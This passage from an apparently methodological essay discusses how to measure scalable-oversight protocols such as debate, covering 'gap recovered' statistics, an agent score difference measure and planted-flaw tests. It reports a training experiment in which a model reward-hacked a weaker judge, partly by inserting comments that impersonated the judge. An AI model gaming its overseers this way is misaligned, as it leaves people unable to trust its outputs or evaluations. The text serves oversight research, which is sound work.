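A value of 0% means the protocol adds nothing, and 100% means the judge does as well as the strong model. The scale helps compare tests with different amounts of room for improvement, but when the judge is already nearly as good as the model, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies every error.

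Suppose the judge scores 90% alone and 92% with the protocol, and the strong model scores 94%. The protocol has recovered 50% of the gap. One point of noise in the 92% score would move that figure by 25 points, to 25% or 75%. If each of the three scores comes from a separate sample of 400 questions, the standard error of the recovered share is about 41 points, and its 95% interval is roughly −31% to 131%. If the judge scored 60% alone, one point of noise would move the figure by only three points.

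In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker judge approved its solution. The measure here compares training methods instead of verdicts. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 74.7% when a critic argued against each solution. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers, but a one-point change in the debate-trained model's accuracy would move that figure by about 21 points. The published confidence limits imply a rough interval of 17% to 74% for the share recovered.

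The figure also leaves out how accuracy changed as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A lab without an answer key could not tell when to stop training, so this stability may matter more than two points at the peak.

This result limits what we can conclude from tests in which a judge only gives verdicts. A debate that doesn't improve a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may still help once a model has learned to fool that judge. But the benefit depended on careful design. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

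The experiment also gives another example of a ceiling effect. Letting the model answer the critic did not help with the normal judge, but it did help when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words.

### What an oversight test should report

A single accuracy figure can't show which limit a null result reflects. Readers also need these figures:

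| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The judge's accuracy when it sees only the answer | Shows how much the protocol could add |
| The overseen model's accuracy | Gives the score for approving every answer |
| The accuracy of the critic's own verdicts | Gives the score for copying the critic |
| The label ceiling | Shows how many apparent errors are real |
| Approval rates for right and wrong answers, separately | Separates better judgement from general strictness or leniency |

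A judge can score well on accuracy simply by deferring to a truthful model, so *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a different measure, the agent score difference. It compares the judge's belief in a model arguing for the right answer with its belief in one arguing for a wrong answer. If the judge gives these probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. A judge that believes everything gets zero because the measure, like Youden's J, rewards only telling the two cases apart. Its main weakness is that researchers have to instruct a model to argue for the wrong answer, and a model that deceives without being told to might argue differently.

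Researchers should also vary the gap between the judge and the overseen model. With only one judge, a null result caused by the choice of judge can look identical to one caused by a flawed protocol. The easiest way to vary the gap is to show the same debate transcripts to several judges, ranging from one that can barely follow the task to one as good as the critic. If the gain from debate rises and then falls along this range, a null result at either end reflects the choice of judge. If no judge gains even though the critic is clearly better than most of them, the protocol is probably at fault.

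### Tasks without an answer key

All of these figures require known answers, but oversight matters most where nobody has them, such as when a model proposes a research plan. Researchers can partly address this problem by hiding the answers from the judge and using them only for scoring, which puts the judge in roughly the position of someone who has no answer key.

Even with the key hidden, a judge can still check code by tracing a program on a test input and seeing it fail. The judges that gained from debate on code usually made such checks. A critic's objection to a research plan may offer nothing so definite to check, and Kenton and colleagues warn in the training paper that persuasive but false arguments could be much harder to detect on such tasks. Success on code may therefore overstate how well debate would work elsewhere.

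Tests with known answers can also understate debate's value. In the training experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right. Finding a flaw in the reasoning was not enough, because a flawed solution can still end in the right answer, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to find out. But someone reviewing a research plan could send it back once a critic had found a serious flaw.

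Researchers could plant a known flaw in work that has no single right answer, such as a confounding factor in an experimental design, and record how often the judge rejects the flawed version and accepts the sound one. They could also ask the judge about experiments that nobody has run yet and score its verdicts when the results arrive. Planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones, and waiting for results is slow, but both methods would test debate on work that the judge can't verify by running a program.
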